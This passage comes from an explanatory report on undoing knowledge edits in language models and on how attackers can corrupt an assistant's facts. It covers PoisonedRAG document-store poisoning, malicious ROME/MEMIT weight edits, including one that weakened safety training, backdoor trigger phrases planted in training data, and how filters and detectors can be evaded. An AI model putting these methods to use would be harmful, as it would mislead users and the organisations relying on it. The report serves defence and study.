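| AlphaEdit | 50 | 57 | 41 | 49 |

Reversal worked fairly well for ROME. For the two editors that an owner would be more likely to use to edit many facts, reversal restored about half of the chosen facts and disturbed about half of the edits that should have stayed.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using AlphaEdit to write the reconstructed old answers back over the chosen edits. On CounterFact, it reversed about as many edits as the new method and kept more of the others (77% with MEMIT edits and 79% with AlphaEdit edits). On zsRE, it was no better. Reversing one edit at a time did far less harm to the other edits, so the difficulty grows with the number of edits the owner wants to undo.

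### Restoring a record or a saved copy

These methods are meant for someone who has only the edited model. An owner who keeps backups has better options.

To undo an update in a database, the owner restores the old value in one record, and the other records stay the same. If Novak's appointment turns out to be a hoax, the owner can quickly restore Amsel's name and read the record to confirm the change. Undoing the update takes more work if a system such as ERASE has rewritten other records because of the false announcement, since the store then needs a history of which document caused each change. Deleting a fact can be just as simple. In Zhao and colleagues' test, removing records was enough to make a limited memory language model forget invented authors, though an ordinary model may still have a fact in its weights after its record is deleted.

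Restoring a saved copy of the weights brings back the old model exactly, but it also removes every edit made since. If the hoax was the first of 500 edits, the owner has to make the other 499 again, which would take about 2.2 hours at the AlphaEdit speed used in the earlier estimate. The rebuilt model would differ from the one users had by more than the missing hoax, because each edit depends on the weights left by the previous ones. The owner has good reason to test it from the beginning, since in Anand's experiments the order of the edits alone made a large difference to the damage.

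The owner can avoid some of this by saving each change separately. A ROME edit is the product of one column and one row, which for GPT-J means about 20,000 numbers. Subtracting that product undoes the latest edit, apart from rounding errors. But the editor calculated any later edits for weights that included the false one, so removing it may make them work less well. LoRA makes it easier to undo a whole set of updates, because the owner can detach the adapter to restore the original model, but this removes every fact trained into that adapter.

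Backups are a problem when an edit was meant to remove private information. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, compared the weights of Llama 3 8B before and after editing and identified over 99% of the edited subjects from a list of candidates. Anyone who obtains both copies can therefore learn whose data the owner tried to remove and prompt the older model for it. A database backup that still contains the deleted record is no safer, so in either case the owner has to delete the information from the backups too.

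## PoisonedRAG and malicious weight edits: who can tamper with the knowledge

Backups and version histories help an owner who knows that something is wrong, but someone who tampers with an assistant's knowledge will try to go unnoticed. Suppose a fraudster wants Calder's assistant to name an accomplice as chief executive, so that staff send the accomplice contracts to approve. There are three ways to do it:

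| Route | Who can use it | Which answers change | How the owner can find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False text in the store | anyone whose text enters the store | those for which the search returns the text | read the records | delete the record |
| Edit to the weights | anyone who can alter the model file before Calder runs it | the chosen facts, in every copy of that file | compare the file with a trusted original, or question the model | load the original |
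| False text in the training data | anyone who publishes text that the developer collects | those the model learned from the text, in every copy of the model | question the model | train it further or again |

### False texts in a document store

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how little false text it takes to change a RAG system's answers. They took three stores of Wikipedia or web text, chose 100 questions for each, and added five false texts per question. In the main test, the attacker couldn't read the store or try out the search program or the model. These are the percentages of questions that received the attacker's answer from PaLM 2, a Google model, and from GPT-4:

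| Texts in the store | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | False share of the retrieved texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| 5.2 million | 99 | 93 | 100 |
| 8.8 million | 91 | 92 | 89 |

The size of the store gave little protection, because the search found the false texts among millions of others. The system put only five texts in each prompt, and nearly all of them were false, so the models had little other text to use. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when false texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved texts. But according to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), some later attacks need only one false text per question.

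An attacker needs only a way to get text into the store. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia editors, website owners and, for a company's private store, insiders. Calder's board announcements may come from two people, but if the assistant also searches supplier documents and news sites, thousands of strangers can write to its store.

### Newer models resist some false texts

*DenialRAG* (2026) compares five attacks on four frontier models and four cheaper ones. All five were less effective on the frontier models, though by very different amounts. A model can reject a claim that contradicts something it knows well, but it has more trouble with a claim that its knowledge is out of date, since that could be true. This is a problem for anyone who uses a store for updates, because an honest announcement about Peter Novak makes the same claim.

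*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance paperwork from technical documents containing planted text. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% with GPT-4o and 84% to 90% with three small open models. These averages cover several kinds of attack, most of which don't concern facts. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never followed planted commands to ignore its instructions or leak information, and the success rates for four kinds of attack were between 0% and 5%, so most of its failures must come from falsified content. If the average gives five kinds equal weight, the rate for falsification is about 45%. GPT-4o accepted the falsified content every time.

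Outdated documents can also mislead a strong model without an attacker. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), they overturned GPT-5.5's answers on 74 of 83 medical items and 12 of 46 legal ones.

### Filters, votes and trusted sources

Most published defences filter the retrieved texts before the model reads them. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, use the fact that false texts written to support one answer tend to resemble each other. Their system retrieves twice as many texts as usual, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then gives each group a score:

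suspicion = r · log(n + 1) / σ

Here r is the group's similarity to the question, n is the number of texts in it, and σ is their average distance from the group's centre. The system deletes the group with the highest score. With five false texts per question, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded between 0% and 13% of the time, depending on the attack and the store. Even the 13% may be too high, because GPT-5 also gave the right answer to 99% of those questions. At least 12% of its responses therefore contained both answers, and in some it may have mentioned the false one only to reject it.

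GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three texts, so it isn't designed to stop a single false one. It also wrongly removed up to 10% of good texts in these tests. If four departments at Calder each write a memo about Novak's appointment, the memos will be relevant, numerous and similar, and the score flags groups of texts like that as suspicious.

Kumar and Sahaym doubt that the usual tests of such filters are informative. At least eight of the 21 published evaluations they examined used false texts that share a telltale feature, which comes from the way PoisonedRAG builds them. When they removed that feature, the RAGuard filter missed 76% of the false texts instead of 19%, and the search still retrieved 93% of them. Twelve of the 21 evaluations also gave no false-positive rate (the share of good texts blocked) for the filter as its users would run it.

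That rate matters because a filter that blocks good texts also blocks updates. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, a filter that looks for contradictions between the retrieved texts blocked 42% of the good ones. It also took 7.3 seconds per query on a desktop processor, which would make each answer much slower. A filter based on perplexity blocked only 0.3% of the good texts, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's original false texts in the Wikipedia store where they tested it.

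Another kind of defence answers the question from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers. With a simple majority vote over five texts, a fraudster would need three false ones to win. But this also makes honest updates harder, because a vote treats a lone true update the same as a lone false one. On the day of Novak's appointment, the search might return one announcement that names Novak and four older documents that name Ruth Amsel, and the vote would go to Amsel.

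The owner can separate documents by source. If only the company secretary can write to the record of directors, the assistant can follow that record even if many other documents contradict it. With a digital signature, the software can also check that the secretary's key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. Kumar and Sahaym list provenance checks and source reliability ratings among existing defences, but their experiments concern filters. A signature doesn't prove that a record is true, so it doesn't help against a dishonest secretary or a stolen key.

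### Malicious edits to the weights

A fraudster who can't write to Calder's store might instead offer the company a model with the false fact already in its weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that knowledge editing suits this purpose well. The software is free, an edit takes seconds or minutes, and an edited model runs at its usual speed. Anyone can download an open model, alter it and share it as an improved version, and the sharing platforms don't check how it was made.

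In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) tested how visible such edits are. They planted 1,025 false medical facts, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar, with rank-one edits like ROME's. Each edit changed one matrix, about 1.1% of the model's weights. The false answers became much more likely, even when the team reworded the prompts, while perplexity stayed the same. The same kind of edit weakened Llama 3 8B's safety training, raising its compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from 2% to 58%.

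Perplexity is a crude check, but Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) got similar results with question-answering tests in *EditRisk-Bench*. After they wrote five false facts into Llama 3 8B with ROME, its score fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 33.0% to 31.9% on questions from web searches. Edits meant to make the model behave unethically also left these scores almost unchanged. They report no loss on mathematics problems either, but this is weak evidence because the unedited model's reported score of 99.6% is implausibly high. Chen and colleagues measured 77.9% for the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

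Locality after the edits was only 42% with ROME and 37% with MEMIT, so an auditor who asked about neighbouring facts would have noticed many changed answers. ROME's weakness on multi-hop questions, which makes it poor at honest updates, also limits how far a false fact spreads. After the ROME edits, the model gave the false answer to 99% of direct questions but reached the attacker's answer on only 21% of multi-hop questions, compared with 16% before the edits.

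Malicious edits may go unnoticed, even though long sequences of edits badly damage a model. A fraudster may need only one edit, such as a false name for a company's chief executive, whereas the worst damage in honest use comes after hundreds or thousands. Youssef and colleagues also point out that researchers have fixed some of the faults in editing methods, including the way a single edit could ruin a model with the original ROME code.

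A stronger objection is that most people use models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers control the weights. Youssef and colleagues accept this, but note that journalists and organizations with private data often prefer to run open models themselves, and that a developer's own employees could make an edit. If Calder uses a large developer's model over the internet, it has less to fear from strangers who alter model files. But it can't inspect the weights, so it has to trust the developer.

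### How to find an edited model

The simplest check is a hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if any weight changes. Han and colleagues suggest comparing a downloaded file's hash with the one from the official source. A match means nobody has altered the file since the developer published it. However, a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering if someone has openly fine-tuned the model, because honest training changes the hash too. Han and colleagues therefore also propose keeping a permanent log of every change to a model and requiring the updated model to pass medical tests before anyone accepts it. They note that nobody has tried these measures on a large scale.

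An auditor who has the original weights can learn more by subtracting them from the suspect weights. The rank of the difference is the number of independent directions in it. Sun and colleagues explain that after a batch of MEMIT edits, the rank normally equals the number of edited facts, so a batch of 12 facts leaves a difference of rank 12. The count works only if the editor changed nothing else, since fine-tuning would add many other directions. Sun and colleagues also used the difference to identify the edited subjects, and they designed a way to hide those subjects among decoys. They meant it to protect people whose data an owner has removed, but it could also hide a malicious edit.

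Without the original, the auditor has to rely on statistical signs. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) reports that simple classifiers can reliably tell edited facts from unedited ones using the model's internal vectors and output probabilities. The classifiers also worked on models and datasets not used in training, but the auditor has to decide which facts to test. Mao and colleagues found that such detectors work poorly on editing methods they weren't trained on. An attacker can choose one of those methods, so a clean result isn't strong evidence that a model is safe.

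### False text in the training data

Even an official model can contain planted material, because its facts come from text that other people wrote. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents teaching the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

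Inserting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, while 100 weren't enough at any size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When the team fine-tuned an existing model, the absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

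Nothing else in the training text contradicts a made-up trigger phrase, but a false claim about a company's chief executive has to compete with true ones. So 250 web pages might not be enough to make every future model name the wrong person. It may be easier to plant a false claim about a small company such as Calder, since fewer pages mention it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that is closer to changing facts. Models were trained on public discussions with planted comments that favoured one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, preference for the favoured entity rose from 55.3% to 58.3% when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, and to 73.9% at 0.1%. Instruction tuning removed about 60% of the effect in the smallest model and more than 85% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

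The result for trigger phrases may not apply to other kinds of harm either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mixed gibberish or unexpected French into the training text and measured how well models then predicted clean text. The models' sensitivity to the added text depended on their size and how far training had progressed.

### Is a readable store safer?

A store is easier to inspect and repair than a set of weights, but more people can write to it, and they do so more often. A rough way to weigh these against each other is

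wrong answers = successful attacks × affected questions per day × days until repair

Suppose staff ask the assistant 20 times a day who can approve a contract. If somebody notices a false record in the store after two days, the assistant will have given 40 wrong answers, compared with 1,800 if a false fact in the weights goes unnoticed for 90 days. With these invented figures, attacks on the store would have to succeed more than 45 times as often as attacks on the weights to do more harm.

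The advantage disappears if nobody reads the records, because a false record can then last as long as a false weight edit. Calder can check 20 changes a day to its own records, but not 10,000 new web pages. Deleting one false text may not be enough if the attacker added others or can add it again.

Using a separate store also doesn't protect the weights from tampering. Han and colleagues warn that a manipulated model could mislead users even when it retrieves its information from a database. The company therefore has to guard both the store and the weights, whether its assistant uses ordinary RAG or a limited memory language model. Conditional memory has the same weakness as the weights, because its table comes as part of the model.

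For important facts, such as who can approve a contract, the safest option is probably a small store that few people can edit, with signed records and a log of changes, used with a model whose hash matches the developer's. Web pages and supplier documents belong in a separate store that can't override it. Without such controls, a store that anyone on the web can add to may well be easier to corrupt than the weights of a model from a trusted developer.
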